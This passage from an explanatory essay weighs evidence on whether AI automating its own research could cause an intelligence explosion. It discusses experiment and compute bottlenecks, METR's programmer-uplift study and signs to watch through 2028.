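People also disagree about how far better thinking can make up for scarce experiments. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster with the same computers, progress might be 50 times faster. He thought that making the computers 1,000 times faster, without changing the researchers, would make progress at most five times faster. Forethought's rough calculation, which is similar, assumes that ten times as much research labour makes software progress about three times as fast (the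 square root of ten), so 1,000 times as much labour would make it about 32 times as fast.

Under Amdahl's law, if half of research time is spent waiting for experiments that no one can shorten or avoid, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace of research. Under the square-root rule there is no maximum, because a cleverer researcher can always learn more from each experiment.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour could replace computing. They found that it readily could in one version of their analysis, but not in the other, which took account of the growing cost of experiments on the largest models. Which version is right depends on whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, and the data didn't show whether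 they do.

Training takes calendar time too. If each new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four generations a year, even if the AI has all the data it needs. Better software would let a company train an equally good model in less time, but a company that always uses the gain to train a better model instead will still wait three months for each one. Forethought notes that for an explosion to become very fast, companies will probably have to use less computing for each training run.

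Forethought describes two other feedback loops that would relax the limit on experiments. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more chips. But building a chip factory currently takes years.

### What has happened so far

AI has recently improved faster than some careful observers expected. Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes one forecaster's predictions for the year, made in mid-January. One was the length of the longest software task that AI would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too low. The prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a leading mathematics journal also seemed wrong at first, though this later became less clear.

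Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is causing it, because companies also bought more chips and data. To measure AI's contribution, we would need to know how fast the same people would have worked without it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks on software they knew well. It chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, although afterwards they believed it had saved them time.

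That result is out of date, since AI agents have become much better at programming. METR began a follow-up with newer tools, but the results are hard to interpret because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. A randomised comparison of whole research teams would be more informative but much harder to arrange.

Measurements of single tasks can exaggerate how much AI speeds up research overall. Anthropic found that Claude could make some training code run 52 times as fast, as described in the previous section, but researchers also do many other things. If programming takes 40% of their time and AI makes it five times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that the research as a whole goes about 1.5 times as fast.

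It is also somewhat uncertain how much past progress came from better methods. Reed cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the improvement in efficiency to better data. Forethought finds this quite plausible and says that, if it is true, forecasts of an explosion, including its own, were too aggressive. If people supplied those data, estimates based on past progress would overstate what AI could achieve by working on software alone.

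Epoch, a research organisation, found that models anyone can download lag the best private ones by only about four months. Patel takes this as evidence that data matter most, because competitors can copy data by questioning a rival's model but can't copy its training tricks that way. But in his December essay, he suggested that companies stay close because they hire each other's staff, hear rumours and take each other's products apart. Those routes would also spread training tricks.

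### What to look for by the end of 2028

Both views expect AI to keep improving, so better test scores won't settle the dispute. On the fast view, once AI matches human researchers, each doubling of software should take less time than the last, even if a company adds no chips. Lambert expects progress to stay roughly linear even as a company adds more and more agents and computing power.

Companies' spending on human experts should also help distinguish the two views. If Forethought is right, companies will need experts less once AI can produce better examples than people can. If Reed and Patel are right, companies will keep paying for demonstrations, one occupation at a time, and will offer customers discounts or better models in exchange for permission to learn from the customers' work. Rising spending before AI matches human researchers would fit both views, since Forethought expects companies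 to need human data at that stage.

The two sides also disagree about where new abilities will appear. Reed expects AI to remain very uneven, with large gains in programming and mathematics and much smaller ones in jobs that nobody has recorded. On the fast view, an AI from a data centre will need only a little practice to learn unfamiliar jobs. A company could test this by giving a new model a month with specialised software it was not trained on, and comparing its progress with a new employee's.

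Patel has offered to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026. Losing would count against his view that the job requires too much thinking about unfamiliar problems for AI to take over by then. The fast view could still be right if he wins, because Forethought doesn't say when the explosion would start. Forecasters who do give dates keep changing them. Transformer reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed his forecast back by a few years and later brought it forward by 11 months.
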